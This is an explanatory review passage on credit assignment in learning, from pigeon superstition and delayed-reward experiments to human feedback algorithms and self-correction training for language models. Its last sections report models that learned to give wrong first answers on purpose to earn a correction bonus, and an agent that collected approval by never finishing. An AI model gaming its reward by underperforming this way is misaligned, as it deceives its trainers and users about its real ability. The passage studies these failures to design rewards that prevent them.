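Skinner gave little quantitative evidence of what his pigeons did and when. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the study with six birds and recorded 16 kinds of behaviour second by second. Four birds received free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. In a comparison condition, the birds had to peck a key to get food.

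Soon after eating, the birds circled, flapped their wings or pecked at the floor. These *interim activities* usually ended well before the next food arrived, so accidental reinforcement cannot easily explain them. Later in the interval, each bird settled into a *terminal response* that continued until the food came. On the 12-second schedule, the terminal response began 6 to 8 seconds after the previous food.

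The terminal response came just before food, as Skinner's explanation requires. But if chance had selected it, different birds should have developed different habits, and nearly all of them pecked at the wall around the food opening. The one clear exception, a bird that put its head into the opening when food came at irregular intervals, switched to pecking on the 12-second schedule. The sequence of behaviour hardly changed when the birds had to peck for their food. Staddon and Simmelhag compared the pecking to a 1969 result in which pigeons kept pecking a lit key that signalled food even though each peck cancelled the food.

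Other experiments support the same conclusion. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe nine by Timberlake and Lucas, in which nearly all the pigeons turned away after eating and came back to the food hopper before the next delivery. They behaved much the same under a rule that withheld food if they were near the hopper during the last three seconds before it was due. In several other studies, researchers trained pigeons to peck for food, then gave them food whether or not they pecked. The pecks had been coming just before food, so accidental reinforcement should have kept the birds pecking, but in many cases they almost stopped.

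Most of what Skinner saw was therefore probably behaviour that pigeons show whenever they expect food. Rewards that come regardless of behaviour do not often produce superstitions in people either. When Ono gave 20 students three levers and rewards that did not depend on using them, only three developed consistent superstitious habits. Accidental reinforcement is more likely in the two-button experiment, because participants do earn points by pressing one of the buttons, and pressing the ineffective button first makes the next press on the effective one more likely to succeed.

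People can also form false beliefs about a reward without developing a fixed habit. Heltzer and Vyse asked 24 students to find out how to earn points by moving a circle across a grid with two keys. Any route to the opposite corner was equally good. One group of eight got a point for every successful route, a second group of eight for every second one, and a third for a random half of them. Afterwards, one student in the first group, two in the second and six in the third described a rule that did not exist, such as having to take a particular path.

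Students who got a point every second time and those who got one at random earned similar totals, so the unpredictability seems to have caused the false rules. In the random group, the two students who repeated the same route most often were the only ones who did not describe a false rule. Because they kept their actions the same, they could see that the points varied anyway.

### How much a delay slows learning

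Cardinal and Cheung (2005), in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, gave rats two levers. Each press on one lever delivered a food pellet immediately, after 10 seconds or after 20 seconds, depending on the group. The other lever did nothing. Each delay had a control group of eight rats with undamaged brains.

Over 14 sessions, all three control groups learned to press the working lever more than the useless one. The delays slowed this learning and lowered the pressing rate the rats eventually reached. Rats with a delay also pressed the useless lever slightly more, as they would if some credit had gone to the wrong lever. But only the 10-second group differed reliably from the group without a delay, so this is weak evidence of misplaced credit.

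The rats could press again while they waited, so a pellet earned by one press might arrive just after another. For this reason, Cardinal and Cheung also measured the time from the latest press to the food, which could be shorter than the programmed delay. A rat that credited the latest press on the working lever with food earned by an earlier one still learned to press the right lever. The mistake would have done more harm if the latest press had been on the useless lever.

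In other rats, the researchers damaged the core of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward learning. These rats learned at least as well as the controls when food came immediately, but worse when it came 10 or 20 seconds later. The damage evidently impaired their ability to connect a press with later food, rather than their ability to learn from food in general.

A signal during the delay can help, depending on when it comes. In *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance* (2022), Alcalá, Kirkden and colleagues had 81 students play a game in which pressing the space bar could cause an explosion 2 or 6 seconds later. In some rounds every press worked, and in others two thirds did. In half the rounds, the sky turned grey for half a second, starting 1.5 seconds after each successful press. After each two-minute round, the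 students rated from 0 to 100 how far their presses had caused the explosions.

| Delay before the explosion | Grey flash | Average presses | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | No | 36.7 | 65.6 |
| 2 seconds | Yes | 33.0 | 65.3 |
| 6 seconds | No | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| 6 seconds | Yes | 32.2 | 56.6 |

With the 6-second delay, the flash increased both pressing and the students' ratings of how well their presses worked. With the 2-second delay, it reduced pressing and barely changed the ratings. Alcalá and colleagues interpret the result at the shorter delay as competition, with the flash taking some of the credit for the outcome. At the longer delay, they think the flash helps connect the press to the outcome.

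In a second experiment, the delay was always 6 seconds, and the flash came at the beginning of the delay, at the end or not at all. Students rated their influence at 48.1 with a flash at the beginning, 36.7 with one at the end and 31.0 without one. They also pressed most, 37.1 times, when the flash came at the beginning. The flash was therefore most useful when it came soon after the press, even though students then waited longer between the flash and the explosion.

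Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, explains how such a marker works in an actor-critic learner with eligibility traces. If a signal has reliably come before a reward, the critic assigns it value, so the signal produces a TD error as soon as it appears, while the action's trace is still strong. The delay that matters for learning is therefore the time from the action to the first reliable sign of a reward, not to the reward itself. If a trace keeps 72% of its strength per step, an action six steps before the reward has a weight of 14% when the reward arrives, but a weight of 72% when a marker appears one step after the action. Cesarano's account is theoretical and does not by itself predict the drop in pressing that Alcalá and colleagues found with the 2-second delay.

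### Bringing the earlier choice back to mind

People can also connect a late outcome with an action by recalling the action when the outcome arrives. Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues looked for signs of this in brain scans of 20 people (*Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, 2025). Participants chose between two abstract shapes, each leading to one of two gift cards with a probability that changed slowly. In one condition, they saw the outcome of their choice after a delay. In the other, they made another choice before seeing the outcome of the first.

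In both conditions, participants mostly credited the choice that had produced the outcome, though less precisely when they had made another choice in between. When there was no choice in between, the researchers could tell from brain activity at the time of the outcome which shape the person had chosen. This information was present in the left lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, and in the right hippocampus, which is important for memory.

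When people made another choice before the outcome appeared, the same analysis did not reliably identify the earlier choice anywhere in the brain. However, activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, indicated which choice still had an outcome pending. The more clearly it did so, the more clearly the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus represented that choice when its outcome appeared. The evidence that people bring the earlier choice back to mind is therefore direct for a simple delay but less so when another choice intervenes.

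A screen told the participants whether an outcome was for their "latest choice" or their "previous choice", so they did not have to work this out themselves. The experiment shows how the brain may use this information, but not how a person would discover it from the rewards alone.

### When rewards overlap and their delays are unknown

The problem is harder for an algorithm that keeps acting while it waits for rewards and does not know how late they are. This happens, for example, when human trainers take time to react. Suppose that action A always earns 1 point three steps later and action B earns nothing. The agent takes A at step 1 and B at step 3, and a point arrives at step 4. The agent could have earned it with A three steps earlier or with B one step earlier. A trace that keeps 72% of its strength per step gives B a weight of 72% and A a weight of 37%, so B gets almost twice as much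 credit as A even though it earned nothing.

More experience doesn't necessarily help. If the agent takes A on every odd step and B on every even step, a point arrives on every even step from step 4 onwards. "A earns a point three steps later" and "B earns a point two steps later" both predict these points. The agent can't tell which is true unless it varies its actions or gets more information.

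A time stamp solves the problem by labelling each point with the step that earned it. A marker can do the same if it appears right after the useful action, before the agent does anything else. If the agent knows that the delay is always three steps, it can count back from the reward. If delays vary, knowing their average is not enough, because rewards can arrive in a different order from the actions that earned them. For example, a reward for step 1 that is delayed by five steps arrives at step 6, after a reward for step 2 that is delayed by one step has arrived at step 3.

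Without a time stamp, a marker or a known delay, the agent can't reliably match each reward to its action, but it may still be able to find out which action is better on average. Suppose no delay is longer than five steps, and the agent takes A for 100 steps and then B for 100. After the switch, only points that arrive in the first five steps can come from A, so the agent can ignore those and credit later ones to B. This works like a self-imposed changeover delay and has a similar drawback, because the agent must stay with each action for a long time even if that action turns out to be worthless. The method also works only if each action earns its points independently. If a point requires A followed by B, long runs of either action will earn almost nothing.

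## Feedback that depends on how the learner behaved before

An owner who scolds a dog for taking fifteen minutes to come back might have been delighted by the same return a month earlier, when the dog never came back. With *policy-dependent feedback*, the same action in the same place can earn praise or punishment, depending on how the learner behaved before.

### The virtual dog

Human trainers often give less praise as a learner improves. This could be because they grade it relative to its current behaviour or because they are tired. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) looked for a switch from praise to punishment for the same step, which tiredness wouldn't explain.

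They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without walking on green squares. After every step, the participant set a slider to a value between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

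The researchers had programmed all the dog's walks in advance, so it didn't learn. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed examples of all three. Each dog behaved as described for the first two walks, but on the third, every dog took the alright dog's route. The table shows the feedback for the first step of that third walk.

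| First two walks | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The last column gives the results of Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether a group's scores lean to one side of zero. A Kruskal-Wallis test across all three groups also found a difference (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, scores after bad behaviour differed from those in both other groups (p < 0.01, corrected for multiple comparisons), but the other two groups did not differ reliably from each other.

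The evidence that the dog's earlier behavior affected the feedback is stronger than the evidence that people praised the improving dog. A two-sided test of the improving dog's feedback scores would give a p-value of about 0.09. The mean of those scores is also far below the median, so some participants must have punished the step quite heavily.

### The same scores as a reward and as an advantage

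Someone training a badly behaved dog to behave well would probably praise the long route at first and punish it later. If the dog treats each score as a fixed reward for that route, the reinforcement is contradictory. A learner that averaged the three medians would value the step at −5.8 and avoid it, even though the step is an improvement for a dog that usually walks across the green squares.

The scores make more sense as advantages. Suppose a learner can take three actions, with returns of 0, 1 and 2. Their advantages depend on what the learner usually does:

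| What the learner usually does | Average return | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost always the worst action | About 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Each action a third of the time | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Almost always the best action | About 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The middle action scores +1 when the learner usually takes the worst action and −1 when it usually takes the best. MacGlashan and colleagues make this argument for any three actions of increasing value. The order of the actions never changes, so the best action scores highest at any one stage of training. But a learner that compares scores from different stages can rank the actions wrongly. The middle action's +1 early in training is higher than the best action's 0 late in training, although the best action is worth twice as much.

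Advantages also match the feedback that behaviour analysts teach animal trainers to give. Trainers learn to reduce praise as a good habit forms, give larger rewards for larger improvements, and reward a rough version of a behaviour at first, then punish it once the animal can do better.

Advantage doesn't explain all of the virtual dog results. A dog that took the alright route three times was behaving as usual, so its first step had zero advantage, yet participants gave that step −18.3 on average. Advantage also predicts that participants would score the previously good dog most harshly, but they didn't. Perhaps people with an alright dog had already punished the long route twice and expected the dog to have learned from it. They may also have been comparing the dog with one that took the best route.

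Other research supports comparing a learner's behaviour with the best possible behaviour. In *partial return* models, people choosing between two short clips of behaviour prefer the one with more total reward. In *regret* models, they prefer the one that departs less from the best possible behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that regret described real human preferences better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives the example of two clips that both have a total reward of −2, where only one shows optimal behaviour. People would prefer the optimal clip under the regret model but have no preference under the partial return model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two models predict the same preferences if both clips start in the same state and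 run to the end of the task, and outcomes don't depend on chance.

If people scored by regret alone, which measures behaviour against a fixed standard, all three dogs would get the same score. The participants' scores fit a mixture better, in which people expect better behaviour than the dog usually shows but adjust that expectation to its history.

### Why the trainer's standard can change

A changing standard needn't mislead a policy-gradient learner, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias its updates. If b(s) is the baseline for state s, subtracting it changes the average update by:

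−Σₐ π(a | s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = −b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = −b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The first step works because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm equals the gradient of the probability itself. The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0.

Suppose the learner takes each of the three actions a third of the time, and one parameter controls its preference for the best action. The gradient term for this parameter is 2/3 when the learner takes the best action and −1/3 when it takes either of the others. The table shows the updates for three baselines, before multiplying by the learning rate.

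| Baseline | After the worst action | After the middle action | After the best action | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 | +1.33 | +0.33 |
| 1 | +0.33 | 0 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| 100 | +33.33 | +33 | −65.33 | +0.33 |

Even an absurd baseline of 100 leaves the average update unchanged, but it makes individual updates so large that the learner would need far more attempts to find the right direction. A trainer can therefore be lenient or harsh, and become stricter as the learner improves. But at any moment, the trainer must hold every action in the same situation to the same standard.

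### TAMER and COACH

Knox and Stone's TAMER algorithm, which learns from human trainers, treats their feedback as a fixed judgement of an action in a state. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, explain that it trains a model to predict the feedback and then picks the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards, because it relies on the trainer to consider an action's consequences when giving feedback. A later version that used a deep neural network performed its task better than its human trainers did.

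MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, to treat feedback as an advantage. Its update is:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

Here f is the human trainer's feedback. The fraction equals ∇ log π(a | s), so this is the REINFORCE rule with f in place of the return, and the trainer acts as the critic.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the feedback on average satisfies this condition:

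E[f] = Qπ(s, a) − v(s)

Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The standard v(s) can be anything that doesn't depend on the action. If it is the value of the state, the feedback equals the advantage.

People also take time to react, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so on a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, feedback arrives 6 to 24 decisions late. MacGlashan and colleagues credited each score to the decision six steps earlier and used an eligibility trace to spread some credit further back. For ordinary feedback, the trace kept 95% of its strength per step, so a decision made 0.8 seconds before the score still received about 40% of full credit. TAMER instead spread each score evenly over the decisions made between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier.

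Estimates of this delay vary between studies. *GUIDE* (2024) describes a simpler arrangement in which trainers give a continuous score by hovering a mouse over a scale. Its developers thought it reasonable to assume a constant delay for this kind of feedback and used the same delay in all their studies.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared TAMER, COACH and Q-learning in a simulation. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action from immediate rewards. The agent had to cross a grid while avoiding a row of bad squares. A program gave three kinds of feedback, and the researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

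| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards only for the goal and the bad squares | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
| Fixed approval for each correct action | Poor | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Advantage under the current policy | Poor for most of training, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

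Q-learning did poorly with fixed approval because it could keep collecting approval by not finishing, an example of a reward cycle. Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. The program calculated exact advantages, which a person cannot do, so the last row doesn't show how well COACH learns from real people. Zhang and colleagues add that the kind of feedback people give may vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions.

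In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can settle on a poor policy if the trainer gives ordinary rewards. In their example, going right earns 10 at once, while going left earns 4 and then 10 on the next step. Going left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH has no discount factor and always prefers going left. They also argue that COACH can go wrong when the trainer only marks each action as correct or incorrect.

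The E-COACH variant discounts later feedback and is proven to converge with all three kinds of feedback. However, it may converge to a local optimum or a saddle point, where learning can stall, rather than to the best policy.

### How praise made a robot unlearn a behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The trainer used a game controller to give scores of +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes:

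- approaching a pink ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- backing away from the ball when it was near and turning away when it was far
- following the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- going to the cylinder, which the trainer taught by first using the ball as a lure

With TAMER, the robot learned the first three behaviors but not the last two. It forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, so it drifted off course when it had to alternate between them. The lure method failed because TAMER couldn't reinforce a long series of past actions. COACH had a second trace for this purpose, which the trainer activated by giving feedback of +4. This trace kept 99.99% of its strength at each step, so it took nearly four minutes to fade by half.

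The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately praised the robot less as it improved. The experiment therefore shows that COACH can work with a camera and a fast robot, but not how well it would work with an untrained owner.

The researchers then set up a case in which praise made TAMER unlearn a behaviour. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large score, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they gave it a single reward for staying still, it moved forward.

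TAMER had learned to predict a large score for staying, so a small one lowered its prediction. Suppose it predicted 8 for staying and 5 for moving forward. If a score of 1 moves the prediction for staying halfway towards 1, that prediction falls to 4.5, and TAMER now prefers moving forward. With COACH, any positive score makes the action more likely, so a trainer can gradually reduce praise without discouraging the action.

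The same problem arises when engineers save human scores to train a reward model, a program that takes over scoring when the person leaves. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed feedback from 50 people who each watched agents learn three games. They suspected that people reward exploration early on but later expect the agent to pursue the goal. Their plots show that similar behaviour often received very different scores, especially in the two games that required more exploration. But the plots don't show when people gave each score, so they can't distinguish a changing standard from tiredness or carelessness.

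Ji and Chen address this by comparing scores only within five-second windows, when the person's standard has had little time to change. Each window contains ten short clips, which form 45 pairs. The method treats a pair as tied if the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, and otherwise records which clip the person preferred. When feedback quality was good, agents trained on these preferences did better than agents trained on the raw scores. Combining the reward models from different people made the results less dependent on any one trainer.

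### When the trainer misjudges the learner

A trainer can't see the learner's policy, so has to estimate it from behaviour. Some errors in that estimate do little harm. Suppose a trainer thinks the learner in the three-action example still usually takes the worst action, when it now usually takes the best. The trainer will score the actions 0, +1 and +2 instead of −2, −1 and 0. Because every score is too high by the same 2 points, the average update doesn't change.

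The mistake matters more if the trainer's estimate depends on the action they have just seen. For example, the middle action might remind the trainer of the learner's old bad habits and earn +1 as an improvement, while the best action might convince the trainer that the learner is already good and earn 0 as no improvement. The learner would then come to prefer the middle action, because the trainer judged the two actions by different standards.

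A trainer can also be wrong about what the learner will do next. The warehouse robot's left turn has a return of 8.1 if the robot carries on down the corridor to the large parcel. If the robot currently turns back 60% of the time and gets nothing, the left turn is worth only 3.24 on average, less than the 4 for turning right. A trainer who assumes the robot will carry on will praise the left turn, even though it is the worse choice under the robot's current policy. This praise might still help later, since left will be the better turn once the robot has learned to finish the route.

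Eligibility traces make errors in the standard more harmful. Shah and colleagues use the fact that later advantages average zero whatever the earlier action was, so exact advantage feedback adds noise to a trace but no bias. Suppose a trainer scores every step one point too low. These errors cancel without a trace, but with a long trace each action also loses credit for the missing points on all later steps, so the learner comes to favour actions that end the task quickly. If the trainer scores every step one point too high, the learner has an incentive to prolong the task.

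### Do people grade language models against their expectations?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether people judge language models relative to what they expect. The virtual dog study changed the learner's past behaviour while keeping its present behaviour the same. Neither 2026 study did this, so they test policy-dependent feedback less directly.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people do three tasks with one of six models. A web page described the model either accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Before using it, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. After using it, the first group lowered its ratings and the second raised them.

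Whether the model had met people's expectations reliably predicted how their ratings of it changed, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 for its usefulness and ease of use and 0.50 for its intelligence. The quality of what they produced with it did not. However, asking whether a model met expectations is similar to asking whether opinions of it changed, since someone who says it fell short is nearly saying that their opinion of it dropped.

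People with high expectations still rated the model higher after using it than people with low expectations did. If people graded purely relative to their expectations, the group that expected less should have given the same model higher ratings. Expectations therefore seem to work both as a standard that a model can fail to meet and as a first impression that partly persists.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers are bad. The researchers analysed 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models whose versions had not changed.

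For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% overall, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.90 points a month among returning voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address. New voters were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month. But in 2024, when people picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the beginning.

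Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison did not make people harsher in the next one. This differs from the virtual dog study, where two walks were enough to change the feedback. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rise gradually as they get used to better AI. Their data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the models on the site improved at an almost steady rate, which makes their effect hard to separate from that of anything else that changed steadily over those months. For example, people might have become better at noticing flaws, or have asked harder questions in ways the data did not capture.

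People were more likely to reject the same answer in 2024 than in 2023, so a model trained on labels from both years could be both rewarded and penalized for it. Comparing two answers at the same time largely avoids this problem because people judge both by the same standard. Group-relative scoring applies a similar idea to several answers at once.

For labels that judge a single answer, Chen and colleagues recommend keeping some unchanged models among those being rated to measure how far the standard has moved. They tested this on 18 models by subtracting the monthly change measured on other models, which reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

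## Rewards for correcting a mistake

Suppose a school grades pupils partly on how many errors they correct between a first draft and a final one. A pupil whose first draft has no errors loses marks for having nothing to correct, and may add a few typos on purpose in the next essay. Like policy-dependent feedback, this grade is relative to the pupil's earlier behaviour. But here that behaviour is part of the same task, so the pupil can lower the standard by writing a worse first draft.

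Researchers face this problem when they train language models to check their own work. In the *two-attempt task*, a model answers a question, is told to check for a possible error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether or not the first answer was right, so the model has to work that out itself. During training, a program compares both answers with the known solution. The outcome can be right-right, wrong-right, right-wrong or wrong-wrong. A *correction bonus* is extra reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

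### When a wrong first answer pays

Let k be the chance that the model keeps a right answer, f the chance that it fixes a wrong one, and R the reward for each outcome. The expected rewards are:

After a right start: k · R(right-right) + (1 − k) · R(right-wrong)

After a wrong start: f · R(wrong-right) + (1 − f) · R(wrong-wrong)

A larger reward for correcting a mistake can give a wrong first answer a higher expected reward than a right one. Suppose correcting a wrong answer earns 1.5, keeping a right answer earns 1, and ending with a wrong answer earns −1. If the model fixes 90% of its errors and keeps 95% of its right answers, the expected reward is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90, for a right start and 1.35 − 0.10, or 1.25, for a wrong start. The wrong start has the higher expected reward whenever the model can fix more than 76% of its errors. If correcting a wrong answer also earned 1, the expected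 reward for a wrong start would be only 0.80.

Models rarely fix 90% of their genuine errors. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained a model that fixed only 14.5% of its wrong answers to maths problems. At that rate, a wrong start would be worth −0.64. But a model can easily fix an error on a question it knows how to answer, so the bonus encourages errors on easy questions. Such an error is deliberate only in the sense that training has made it more likely because it increases the reward.

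The bonus for correcting a mistake can directly encourage a first error only if the learning algorithm credits the first answer with the reward for the second. The methods researchers have tried differ in whether they do this.

### When corrections earn more than right answers

In *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Guo and colleagues tested the effect of giving the two successes different rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, on maths and science questions. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. Each pair of answers received a single reward, so both answers shared the credit for a correction.

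When a wrong first answer followed by a right second answer earned more than two right answers, the accuracy of the first answers collapsed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to answer wrongly on purpose to earn the higher reward for correcting itself. When two right answers earned more, the accuracy of the first answers did not collapse, but the second answers were hardly more accurate than the first. The model had become too conservative and had not learned to check its work.

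The incentive to make errors is the most likely cause of the collapse in accuracy, which happened with the reward that made errors advantageous but not with the opposite reward. The collapse alone wouldn't be enough to establish this, since training can also break down for other reasons.

Their remedy, AdaPO (Adaptive Policy Optimization), changes the rewards for each question according to how often the model gets it wrong. The program samples several first answers and calculates the error rate P. A right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with these adjustments:

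- right-right: 1 − (P − 0.6)
- wrong-right: 1 + (P − 0.6)
- right-wrong: −1 + 0.5 · P
- wrong-wrong: −1 − 0.5 · P

The threshold of 0.6 came from a search over possible values. Above it, a correction earns more than a right answer that stays right, and below it, a correction earns less. The sizes of the adjustments come from the preprint, *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss* (2025). A table of settings there swaps the signs for right-right and wrong-right, which would contradict the method's description and is probably a misprint.

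| Outcome | 20% error rate | 50% error rate | 90% error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-right | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Wrong-right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Right-wrong | −0.9 | −0.75 | −0.55 |
| Wrong-wrong | −1.1 | −1.25 | −1.45 |

The penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one shrinks as questions get harder. Otherwise, a model that often makes this change might learn to avoid giving right answers in the first place.

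These rewards remove the incentive to err on questions the model usually gets right. If the model has a 90% chance of fixing an error and a 95% chance of keeping a right answer, starting with a right answer earns more reward on average as long as the error rate is below about 68%. Above that, starting with a wrong answer earns more. This is unlikely to happen on a genuinely hard question, because the model would have to fix about three quarters of its errors on it. But if a model somehow began to err on purpose on most attempts at an easy question, the rising error rate would increase the reward for doing so.

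AdaPO has a second safeguard against this. Many training methods include a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's answers become less like those of a reference model, usually the model before training. AdaPO applies separate penalties to the two answers. When a correction earns more than two right answers, AdaPO strengthens the penalty on the first answer, which makes it harder for the model to start making errors that the reference model wouldn't make. With the published settings, a 90% error rate makes this penalty seven times its minimum. When two right answers earn more, AdaPO instead strengthens the penalty on the second answer, to discourage the model from repeating itself.

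### How AdaPO compared with other methods

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks. They compared AdaPO with ordinary GRPO and with SCoRe, an earlier method for teaching self-correction that Kumar and colleagues developed. These are the average accuracies across the benchmarks:

| Method | First answer | Second answer | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 55.4% | 50.2% | −5.2 |
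| GRPO | 57.0% | 55.8% | −1.2 |
| SCoRe | 51.8% | 54.3% | +2.5 |
| AdaPO | 57.6% | 60.2% | +2.6 |

Asking the untrained model to check its work made its answers worse. After AdaPO training, checking improved them, and average first-answer accuracy did not fall. AdaPO's first answers were better than GRPO's on all eight benchmarks, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much these differences vary between training runs. AdaPO's lead in second answers is larger and more convincing.

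The comparison with SCoRe is less clear. SCoRe's accuracy rose about as much as AdaPO's between the first and second answers, but it started much lower. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, its first answers were right 39.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% before training. Rewarding corrections could have caused this drop. But according to the preprint, the researchers trained SCoRe with a learning rate 40 times as high as AdaPO's, which could also have contributed.

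They also removed parts of AdaPO one at a time. When the rewards for right-right and wrong-right were fixed and equal, accuracy fell from 55.1% on the first answer to 53.8% on the second. Equal rewards give the model no reason to make mistakes on purpose, but in this experiment they didn't teach it to check its work. Without the adaptive KL penalty, accuracy was 56.2% on the first answer and 58.6% on the second, so the adaptive rewards accounted for most of the improvement.

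The full method also leaves out questions on which the sampled pairs were all right-right or all wrong-wrong. With these questions included, the model improved more between its first and second answers, by 3.2 points, but both answers were less accurate. A large gain from correction can therefore result from worse first answers, which leave more to correct.

### Why plain training stopped models from revising

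Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind first had the opposite problem, because their models learned to leave their answers unchanged. They began with supervised training on examples of successful corrections, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and a set of maths problems called MATH. One version made the model worse at rechecking. It changed right answers to wrong ones on 19.6% of the problems and wrong answers to right ones on only 5.4%. Another version included examples of right answers that stayed right. That model scored 55.0% on both attempts and never changed a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one.

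Reinforcement learning produced a similar result. Rewarding only the second answer improved both answers but didn't widen the gap between them, and the model soon stopped proposing different answers.

Kumar and colleagues explain this by noting that two strategies can earn equally high rewards on the training problems. A model can learn to find and fix its errors, or it can learn to answer the training problems correctly the first time and then repeat its answer. This is another case of reward ambiguity, because the training rewards don't show which strategy the model has learned. The difference matters when the model gets a new problem wrong, since repeating the answer doesn't correct it.

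SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, trains the model in two stages to make repetition less attractive:

1. Only the second answer earns a reward, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The first answers therefore keep their usual errors, and the model can earn more only by improving its second answers.
2. Both answers earn 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. The second answer also gets a progress bonus of α · (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers and α is 10.

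After this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 60.0% of the MATH problems right on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. Before training, its accuracy had fallen from 52.6% to 41.4% when it rechecked its work. The gain from rechecking dropped from 4.4 percentage points to 2.2 without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the progress bonus.

The researchers also trained Gemini 1.0 Pro to write code and tested it on the HumanEval benchmark. Before training, its accuracy rose from 53.7% on the first attempt to 56.7% on the second, compared with a rise from 52.4% to 64.6% after training. The 1.3-point drop in first-attempt accuracy amounts to only about two problems on this benchmark.

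### Which answer gets the bonus

If SCoRe had credited both answers with their combined reward, r₁ + r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁), its bonus would have strongly encouraged wrong first answers. Two right answers would earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 1 + α, which is more whenever α is above 1. With α = 10, the corrected mistake would earn 11.

But Kumar and colleagues add the bonus only to the second answer. They state in an appendix that each answer is credited only with its own immediate reward, which is equivalent to a discount factor of zero. The first answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A deliberate error therefore loses that point, and the 11 points for correcting it are credited only to the second answer.

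This choice also changes how the bonus affects the second answer. If the first answer was right, the second gets a reward of 1 for staying right and −10 for becoming wrong. If the first was wrong, the second gets 11 for becoming right and 0 for staying wrong. Either way, the difference between success and failure is 11. The first answer is already fixed when the model writes the second, so the −α · r₁ term in the bonus acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average update. The bonus therefore has the same average effect as multiplying the second answer's reward by 11. It gives that answer more weight relative to the first answer and the KL penalty, but it doesn't favour correcting errors over keeping right answers.

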